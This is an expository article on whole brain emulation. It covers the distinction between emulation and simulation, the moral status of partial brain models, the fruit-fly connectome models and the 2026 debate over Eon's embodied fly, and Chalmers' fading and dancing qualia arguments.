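# Whole brain emulation and the extraction of single experiences: which parts of a brain would be needed

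## What brain emulation, extraction and moral status mean

Whole brain emulation would mean building a computer model that reproduces a brain's causal workings as well as its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic procedure as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then using the scan to build software that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This roadmap, which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, treats emulation as a theoretical technology. It is still theoretical for mammals, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places comprehensive emulation of mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage.

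If a faithful model of a whole brain could see or feel pain, a model of only part of that brain, perhaps a much smaller part, might do so too. A laboratory that ran a model of only the visual cortex or a pain pathway would then need to know whether the model had experiences.

### Emulation and simulation

In ordinary speech, the meanings of "simulation" and "emulation" overlap. Sandberg and Bostrom took "emulation" from computer science, where one program mimics another machine by reproducing its low-level functions. In their usage, a simulation copies a system's outward results, while an emulation copies its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues make this distinction more precise. For them, a simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal causes. An emulation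 matches the outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter, mathematical version. Let a system S have an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which yields outputs O through a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

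A second system T has its own state X and rules F and G. T simulates S if it gives the same outputs, within small tolerances, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same series of inputs. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The added condition excludes systems whose internal states work quite differently from the original's but whose G is chosen to produce the right outputs.

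Taken literally, this definition may rule out brain emulation. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until copy and original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such a copy would not match the original moment by moment, but it would behave in a way the original might well have.

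The definition does not require S to be a whole brain. If S is the visual cortex, for example, I stands for all the signals that the rest of the nervous system sends to it, and the modeller needs a source for those signals.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a large language model (a program that learns statistical patterns in text) trained on one person's diary. The model may convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but it remains a simulation because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory from its causal trace or report that it had none. Nobody has run this comparison, but the thought experiment explains why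 matching behaviour is weak evidence of emulation when the behaviour stays close to the data used to fit the model. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons makes a similar point about language models in general by comparing them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's feathers and muscles.

The phrase "a chosen level of detail" does not specify the level, which is hard to choose. An organisation's grain is the level at which one describes or copies it. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level "computational modules" at level 1 to quantum interactions between molecules at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants seemed to favour levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire discrete pulses, and level 6 adds ion channels, currents and the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters inside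 compartments of each cell. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need detail down to the level of protein complexes.

Any such choice assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, larger processes stop depending on the details of smaller ones. For example, an emulator can reproduce a computer's logic operations without modelling the electric currents that carry them. If the brain has no such level, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question, including whether hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and direct electrical junctions between neurons matter.

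### The parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals and passes them on at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

Discussions of consciousness often refer to four larger structures. The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, and has areas involved in sight, touch and planning. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped bodies near the middle of the brain, passes signals from the senses to the cortex and between cortical areas. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing and heartbeat, and helps keep the rest of the brain awake. The cerebellum lies at the back, beneath the cortex, and is best known for coordinating movement.

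Neurons are spread very unevenly across these structures. The figures below come from *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) and *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities. Both use the same count of neurons in human brains.

| Part of the human brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
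| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| All the rest, including thalamus and brainstem | about 0.7 billion | 0.8% | 8% |

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it is an average over four male brains. A second group, using the same method on five female brains, found an average of about 67 billion. The women were older and their brains lighter, but Goriely finds no clear explanation for the gap. Together, the two studies support only a range for the average, from 61 to 99 billion.

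For running part of a brain, each region's share of the neurons matters more than the total number. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. A model of the human cortex and cerebellum, without any thalamus or brainstem, would qualify with about 99%, while a model that left out only the cerebellum would fail with about 20%. The threshold is reasonable for comparing the size of modelling projects, but it is a poor guide to whether a model contains what an experience needs, because a structure with under 1% of the neurons could be indispensable and one with 80% could be irrelevant.

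### Experience, valence and moral status

A state is an experience if there is something it is like for the system to be in it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Seeing the red of an apple and feeling the pain of a burn are both experiences. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, though some writers use the word for the capacity for any experience. At least in principle, a creature could have experiences without being sentient in the first sense, if it saw shapes and colours but none of its experiences ever felt good or bad.

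According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally to some degree for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Such a being is called a moral patient. The philosophical analysis *Moral Status* adds that obligations to the being must rest on its interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. A car has no moral status because it has no interests, although someone who smashes it may wrong its owner. Some philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, and the encyclopedia reserves the term "full moral status" for the highest.

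How closely experience and moral status are linked is disputed. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which deals with machines in general, allows that consciousness may not be enough for moral status but still uses it as a working criterion, reasoning that the step from no experience to some experience is probably larger than the step from experience to sentience. That reasoning may not apply well to parts of a brain. An animal's brain has circuits for pleasure and pain as well as for sight, and someone who copies only the circuits for sight may leave out valence altogether. The paper also accepts that machines might have only forms of consciousness that do not merit substantial moral consideration. A visual system running alone is a plausible candidate.

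Whether any computer model could have experiences depends partly on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of its material. Its defenders often argue from imagined cases in which artificial parts replace neurons one by one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) observes that without a functionalist view of consciousness, a successful emulation of a human brain need not be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise treat copying a brain's activity and producing a mind as separate achievements. They use "mind emulation" only for a model that has the same kind of subjective states as the original brain. They note that this assumes different physical systems can share a mental state, and set the matter aside.

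### Three ways to extract an experience

Selective extraction means isolating the smallest part of a brain, or of its emulation, that is thought sufficient for a given capacity or experience. The phrase is descriptive, since the literature has no settled name for the idea. Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulations" for emulations of subsystems or small volumes of tissue. They count these as useful milestones but leave them out of their hierarchy of success levels. Zanichelli and colleagues raise the possibility of isolating single regions, such as the cortex or the cerebellum, but leave it unresolved.

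Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has assessed a related idea that it calls the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a brain contains subsystems with experiences that the reporting subject cannot access. This concerns parts of an intact brain. It could be true even if all those parts would lose their experiences when cut off from the rest, and some isolated part could have experiences even if the hypothesis is false.

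"Extracting" an experience could refer to quite different procedures. One, which may be called pruning, is to emulate a whole brain and then delete parts of the emulation. Researchers could run the complete model, record the signals that pass between its regions, delete some regions, and compare the remaining neurons' activity before and after the deletion. The remaining synapses would still reflect learning in which the deleted regions took part. However, pruning requires a finished emulation of the whole brain.

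Modellers can avoid that difficulty by emulating a single region from the start, and much of neuroscience already works this way. The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and Schons notes that existing models of it cover only regions, such as 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. But modellers who do this have no complete run to compare the region with, and they have to decide what would have crossed its borders, using recordings where available and assumptions elsewhere.

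A third procedure, rewriting, replaces the neurons of a region with a simpler algorithm that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (Serruya, 2017) describes a similar procedure for living patients. Implants would record the firing of many neurons and send the recordings in real time to external modules, which would stimulate the brain in response. The modules could be software, chips or living tissue.

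Rewriting requires an understanding of what the replaced part of the brain does, which pruning and regional emulation can largely do without. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a fine-grained model needs a very large inventory of components and the rules by which they change from moment to moment, but its builders may have little idea what a given patch of cortex is for. A coarse model needs far less data and computing power, but its builders must understand the function they are replacing.

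By the definitions above, a rewritten region is a simulation of the old one unless its internal steps also match at the chosen grain. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to use different levels of detail in different places, so a model containing a rewritten region could still count as an emulation of the whole, provided that the discarded detail was not a property that matters. An experimenter can test whether the detail matters for behaviour by watching what the model does. There is no such straightforward test for experience, so rewriting is the most doubtful of the three procedures for preserving what someone feels.

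### Three imagined cases

This section discusses three models of a mouse's brain. In each, every included neuron is assumed to behave as its biological counterpart would, at whatever level of detail turns out to be necessary. None of the three exists at that fidelity.

Case A is a complete mouse emulation in a virtual body. It runs in a closed loop, in which signals to the muscles move virtual limbs, the movement changes what the eyes and skin register, and new signals return to the brain. The body also supplies hormones and other chemical messengers. An observer could watch this mouse explore, freeze or nurse an injured paw, and so would have much the same behavioural evidence about it as about a living animal. Researchers are far from building one. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly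 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses.

Case B is the visual cortex of that mouse alone, fed recorded signals. *Thalamocortical Projection Neuron and Interneuron Numbers in the Visual Thalamic Nuclei* (Evangelio, García-Amado and Clascá, 2018) reports that the mouse visual cortex gets its main input from below the cortex from two groups of cells in the thalamus, the dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus and the lateral posterior complex. The lateral posterior complex has three nuclei, each connected to the visual areas in a different pattern. The recording would have to contain at least the signals from both groups, in addition to signals from other areas of the cortex. Case B runs in an open loop, which means that its inputs are fixed in advance, whatever the cortex does, and its outputs are not sent anywhere.

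Case C consists of the mouse's pain circuits alone, running in a closed loop with no means of report. A small program sends the circuits signals like those from injured skin, and strengthens or weakens the signals according to how the circuits respond. The model has no limbs, voice, face or other output that an observer could read as a sign of distress. Deciding which structures belong in such a model is difficult. Any experiences in case B may have no valence, but any experience in case C would very probably be bad, and the usual evidence for it, an animal's behaviour, would be missing.

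## Fruit-fly brain models and the line between imitation and emulation

Nobody can yet run a complete mouse brain in a virtual body, as in case A, but work on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has come closer. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the whole brain. Researchers turned that map into a working model the same year. In March 2026 a company connected the model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. A video showed the simulated body walking, grooming and feeding like a fly, and people have since argued about how much of this behaviour came from the brain model.

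### A brain model built from a wiring diagram

A connectome contains no rule for how activity spreads. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, supplied the rule by treating every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a neuron that biologists find plausible. Such a neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage, which leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires a pulse, or spike, and resets. For neuron i, the equations are:

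dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T_m

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

g_i → g_i + w_ji each time neuron j fires

Here v_i is the voltage across the cell's membrane and g_i is the drive from other neurons. The first equation pulls the voltage towards the resting level plus the drive, with a time constant T_m of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the drive fade, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The third raises or lowers the drive 1.8 milliseconds after each incoming spike. The resting level is −52 millivolts and the firing threshold is −45. A neuron that fires returns to −52 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

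All 127,400 neurons in the model share these values, whatever their shape or type. They differ only in their connections, whose weights follow one formula:

w_ji = (sign of j) × (number of synapses from j to i) × W_syn

The sign is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues assigned it using software that predicts which transmitter each synapse releases from electron microscope images. They counted neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin. W_syn, the effect of a single synapse, is 0.275 millivolts for every synapse. With these values, one spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. A neuron would need about 160 synapses onto a resting neighbour to make it fire with a single spike, so activity mostly spreads where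 inputs coincide or repeat.

W_syn is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the feeding tube that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar.

They traced that reflex through the brain by making the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at rates from 10 to 200 spikes a second. The activity passed to neurons in the fly's main taste centre, then to cells just upstream of the motor neurons, and finally to MN9. The number of neurons that responded rose from 45 at the lowest rate to 455 at the highest. They then activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons alone, and in other runs silenced them one at a time while the sugar signal continued. They found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could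 each drive MN9 alone. Silencing any one of 14 of these cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth.

Because W_syn was chosen using this pathway, MN9's response to sugar is weak evidence for the model. But the response does depend on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 networks, while it responded in every run of the unshuffled network. The intermediate cells provide a further check. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten respond to sugar in the model, and eight drive MN9.

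A test on a different circuit is more impressive. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by those counts, both groups should excite it. In the model, only the first group excited it strongly, and imaging in live flies showed the same result.

### What the accuracy figures measure

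Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% held. Many of the predictions tested came from a screen of 106 neuron types in the feeding region. They switched on each type with light in live flies, watched for proboscis movement, and compared the result with the firing of MN9 in the model.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
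| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types in the screen do not move the proboscis, so a rule that always predicted "no movement" would have been right about 92 types, or 87%. Shiu and colleagues therefore also report the accuracy without the screen, which is 84%. The ten types that the model correctly predicted would move the proboscis are better evidence for it than the overall percentage.

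Most of the model's errors have identifiable causes. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore misses behaviour that depends on releasing a cell from constant inhibition, which may explain its failure on the Phantom cell type. It also leaves out hormones, slow-acting chemical messengers and direct electrical junctions. Its results depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the researchers counted it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding and the screen's false positives rose from 1% to 16%.

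By the definition in the first section, an emulation must reproduce the original's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Shiu's model partly does this for two circuits, because the experiments tested the intermediate cells as well as the final output. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates, and it has not been tested on most of the brain's other functions.

### Eon's embodied fly

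Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now heads engineering, built its fly mainly from published parts. The brain is Shiu's model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real one, and it moves in a physics simulator. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the two run in a loop with four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
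2. The brain model computes how activity spreads from them.
3. Software reads a few output neurons and turns their firing into simple commands to the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the senses register.

Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, an interval that Eon concedes may be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the simplification is in the third step. In a living fly, over 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. About 15,000 neurons there turn the signals into coordinated movements. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, so Eon's model has no nerve cord. Its software reads a handful of descending neurons instead. One type sets forward speed, two others steer, and another starts grooming, while MN9 triggers feeding. The walking commands go to controllers that engineers had already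 trained to imitate the gait of real flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling combustion.

The virtual fly also has eyes. A separate published model of the fly's motion-vision pathway calculates how 64 types of visual cell would respond, and Eon passes the results into the brain model. The company calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it currently has little effect on what the fly does.

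Eon itself lists further limits. The neurons are highly simplified, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The engineers set by hand how strongly a given firing rate affects, for example, turning speed. The few descending neurons they use cover only a fraction of the fly's behaviours. Eon also warns against treating the result as proof that brain structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

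### Whether a fly had been uploaded

Two days before that technical account appeared, the company's chief executive made a much stronger claim. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only four ingredients: the graph of connections, weights from synapse counts, a map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The list omits the trained controllers that move the legs. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Andregg calling the result "a real uploaded animal" and reports Andregg's comment that nobody knows what its experience is, though Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has any.

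The 91% is the share of predictions that held in Shiu's earlier study, which involved no virtual body. Futurism gave 95% and described it as the model's accuracy in predicting the simulated fly's motor behaviour. The Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, in *Муха на экране* ("The fly on the screen"), traces the 95% to Eon's announcements. Shiu and colleagues report no such overall accuracy. Their own 95% is the share of predictions that agreed between altered versions of the model and the default one. The screen of 106 cell types does work out at 95%, and the publicity figure may have come from it. Neither number measures how much of a fly's behaviour the embodied system reproduces.

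Critics focused on the body. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body already programmed to walk and groom can hide the failures of the brain that steers it, because noisy or badly timed signals still produce a step. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that replacing the connectome with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would produce much the same video.

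This criticism does not weaken the evidence for Shiu's taste and grooming circuits, since those tests did not use a simulated body. But it does mean the video adds little to that evidence. A viewer cannot tell whether the fly stopped to groom because the right neurons fired in the right order or because some signal, however crude, crossed a threshold.

Eon's representatives have defended the work in several ways. Shiu told The Transmitter, for *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (2026), that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in levels. An adviser who helped found the company calls the fly a "partial upload" and regards it as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate, because such a crude model might have produced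 nothing like animal behaviour. That argument has some force for Shiu's model, in which shuffling the wiring nearly always abolished the response to sugar, but less for the walking, which the connectome does not generate.

The phrase "partial upload" also has a drawback. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that if Eon's fly counts as one, then so did Shiu's model before it had a body, and so does any computer model that uses anatomical wiring. The phrase also means something different from "partial emulation". Eon's brain model covers nearly all of the fly's brain at low fidelity, whereas a partial emulation covers only some of a brain's parts but may reproduce them in every relevant detail.

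### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's video, Brunton and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington gave a virtual fly a model of a worm's brain. Their paper, *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking can reveal little about the brain model behind it.

The worm was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system has 302 neurons. As in Shiu's model, the connection weights came from synapse counts, with signs taken from each neuron's transmitter. The model neurons had graded activity instead of spikes, because most of this worm's neurons do not spike. The fly body had 42 actuators for its six legs and 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed the sensor signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random projection, so each neuron received an arbitrary mixture of signals, regardless of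 what it detects in a living worm.

They placed an artificial neural network, the decoder, at the other end to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies. The worm's synapses and the random projection stayed fixed, so training changed only the decoder.

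The sphinx walked realistically, with joint movements and leg coordination like a fly's. A worm has no legs, and the fly's brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's, so the worm's wiring could hardly have contained instructions for a six-legged gait. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a virtual animal can behave realistically without being biologically accurate. They suggest that the worm connectome only supplied activity rich enough for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would have worked as well.

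The team did not run that comparison. The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews, and one reviewer asked the team to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled one or some other simple dynamical system. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. One of these two doubted that the approach would work as easily for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight, and asked how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it to be so.

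These objections matter for explaining why the sphinx walks, but the main result stands. A single case of realistic walking with the wrong brain shows that such walking cannot establish that a brain model is right. The sphinx is weaker evidence about Eon's fly because the two systems were built differently. Eon had published no code, so Brunton and colleagues used their own task and training method. Eon also describes hand-set links to ready-made controllers, whereas the sphinx uses a decoder trained on its brain's activity. In both systems, though, the ability to walk came from outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that without more detail it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu had used shuffled connectomes to answer a similar question about the sugar reflex, but neither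 embodied fly came with such a test.

### The male connectome and the games

Months before Eon's video, other researchers had mapped the nerve cord that its model lacks. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) presented the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. The final version, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The neuroscientist Greg Jefferis, who helped lead the project, says in a statement from HHMI Janelia that the map takes researchers "from eyes to legs in one go". A model based on the map could in principle generate a gait in the nerve cord instead of taking one from a trained controller. Its builders would still have to model the muscles and joints, which the map does not include.

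Within days of the September publication, programmers had connected the map to video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes a version of Super Mario 64 in which Mario jumps and repeatedly walks into walls, and a Minecraft project in which the network drives a fly's movement. The software engineer Alex Wormuth used the map to play the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the network's activity selects the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons. Wormuth calls this reinforcement, while *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes it as punishing mistakes.

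The word "punishing" may overstate what the program does. In a model like Shiu's, a dopamine neuron is just another excitatory cell, and stimulating it changes no synapse unless the programmer adds a learning rule. Whether such a signal could matter morally depends on whether the network could have experiences at all.

The games are weak evidence about the connectome. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for their source code and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those he could inspect do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a demonstration based on the rhythm game Beat Saber acknowledged that it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it performed the task. Mineault writes that the connectome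 is "beside the point" in those cases.

### Tests for an emulated fly

The sphinx suggests the most basic test for any embodied model, which is to replace the connectome in turn with a shuffled version, a random network and a simple script, repeat any training, and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the original wiring does not explain it.

A model that passes should then predict things its builders did not use to fit it. Troitsky Variant lists responses to unfamiliar stimuli, the effects of silencing or activating particular neurons, and recordings kept aside during fitting. The motion-vision model that Eon borrowed has passed the test against recordings not used in fitting. Its builders fixed the wiring, tuned the remaining parameters until the network could detect motion, and then found that its neurons' activity agreed with about 25 independent studies. Shiu's experiments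 meet the silencing and activation test for feeding and grooming. The embodied fly has no comparable record, and in the autumn of 2026 Troitsky Variant could still find no peer-reviewed paper on how Eon had combined its parts.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants the comparison to include activity inside the brain, even when the fly is at rest. A living fly has a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulated fly should have the same patch, moving in the same way. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar integrate-and-fire model has reproduced this behaviour. Their own model would fail any comparison at rest, because none of its neurons fire without outside stimulation.

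The foundation also asks whether the copy's behaviour changes with its internal state, as a living fly's does when it is hungry, so a model without hunger cannot pass. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* sets a higher standard. The copy should respond to new situations as the original would have, for as long as it runs, and reliably enough that the results of experiments on it apply to living flies.

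The most demanding test is whether an upload carries the memories of the particular animal that was scanned, a question the Carboncopies Foundation asks. Researchers could train a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain and check whether the copy also avoids the odour while a copy of an untrained fly does not. Current models are poorly suited to this test because they infer the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, which is only a rough guide to the strengths that learning changes.

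## Whether a faithful emulation would have experiences

A model could pass every test in the previous section and still leave open whether it had any experiences. People who think that a faithful emulation would have them often rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Experience depends on the physical brain.
2. What matters in the brain is its causal organisation at some grain.
3. A computer can implement that organisation.

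If all three are true, a faithful emulation has the same experiences as the original brain. Whether the copy would be the same person is a separate question.

The first premise is the least disputed because it excludes only views on which someone's experience could change while everything physical stayed the same. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) separates the question of how strongly experience is tied to the brain from that of which physical properties it is tied to. A dualist, who believes that experience is something beyond the physical, can accept the premise if laws of nature link each experience to a physical state. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that a dualist can even accept that the right organisation is enough to produce experience.

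### What counts as the same organisation

Chalmers defends the second premise in a precise form, which he calls the principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. To describe a functional organisation, one specifies:

- a number of components
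- the possible states of each component
- the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and by which the outputs arise.

These are the rules f and g from the first section, applied component by component. The description leaves out what the components are made of. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because a sleeping twin may have my organisation but does not share my experiences.

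Chalmers counts a level of detail as fine enough if it determines everything the system does or would do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, and that a coarser level might be. His principle therefore implies that any detail of the brain that never affects behaviour does not affect experience either, which his opponents deny.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers supports the principle with two thought experiments about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In the fading qualia argument, he assumes, in order to refute it, that a silicon system called Robot has the same organisation as a person, Dave, but no experiences.

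1. Dave is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd and has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would.
2. They replace more neurons until only chips remain. Dave's organisation stays the same throughout, and so does his behaviour. The final system is Robot.
3. Since Robot has no experiences, Dave's must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
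4. A sudden disappearance would mean that swapping one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps.
5. If the disappearance is gradual, some system in the middle, called Joe, has faded experiences. Joe sees a tepid pink where Dave saw bright red, and has a mild twinge where Dave had a headache. But Joe works exactly as Dave did, so he says that the uniforms are bright and his head is throbbing. On a functional account of belief, he also believes it.
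6. Joe is therefore conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers considers this so implausible that we should reject the starting assumption and accept that Robot has experiences.

In an earlier version of the case by the philosopher John Searle, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he believed he could see.

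Anton syndrome presents a more serious difficulty. People with the syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as Dave's.

### Dancing qualia

If the fading argument works, it shows that Robot experiences something, but not that its experiences are like Dave's. Robot might see blue where Dave sees red and be just as right about how vivid its experiences are and how much they contrast. Chalmers therefore gives a further argument, which also starts from the assumption he wants to refute.

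1. Suppose that Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. Compare the systems in which surgeons have replaced 10% of the brain, 20%, and so on. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable steps to join them, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences.
2. Those two systems differ only in one circuit, which makes up no more than a tenth of the brain. It consists of neurons in one system and of chips in the other.
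3. Give the person with the neurons a copy of the silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
4. Flipping the switch changes what the person sees from red to blue. Flipping it back and forth makes the colours "dance".
5. The person's organisation is the same whichever circuit is in control, so the person notices nothing, even when paying full attention.

Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's mistakes. He adds that the molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly while the neurons' roles stay the same. If such changes could alter experience without anyone noticing, everyone's colour experiences might be switching back and forth now.

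Chalmers acknowledges gaps in the argument. It cannot exclude very slight differences in colour or changes at the edge of attention. It also does not apply directly to systems that run at different speeds, because a circuit from one would not work in the other. This matters for emulations, which may run much slower or faster than a brain. Chalmers replies that one could slow down or speed up one system before the swap, and that it would be arbitrary if speed alone could change red to blue.

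Some people may actually have inverted colour experience. On the podcast Mindscape, the philosopher Ned Block describes two genetic forms of red-green colour blindness, each of which puts the same pigment into two types of light-sensitive cell. Someone who inherited both would have the two pigments swapped. They would behave much like everyone else, but on some untested assumptions about how the cells connect to the rest of the visual system, red things would look green to them. This would not refute Chalmers, because the swap changes which inputs drive which cells, and so changes the organisation. But it suggests that similar behaviour is a poor guide to experience, which is a reason to want an emulation rather than a simulation.

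### Objections to the replacement arguments

Both arguments assume that a rational person who pays attention can tell roughly what they are experiencing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, questions whether this would hold after the swap. If the replacement circuit sends the same signals to the front of the brain as the original did, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. Joe's mistake would then be unsurprising, because the thought experiment stipulates that his introspection receives the same inputs as Dave's.

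Block argues that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes by which Joe examines his experience are misfiring. He accuses Chalmers of begging the question, because Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by defining health in terms of functional organisation, which assumes that material makes no difference.

This objection is strong because our evidence that introspection is fairly reliable comes entirely from people with ordinary neurons, which gives little reason to trust introspection in people with chips. But anyone who relies on it must also explain why the changing molecules of an ordinary brain do not alter experience without the person noticing. A biological theory could explain this by identifying the property that matters for experience and showing that it stays constant in a living brain.

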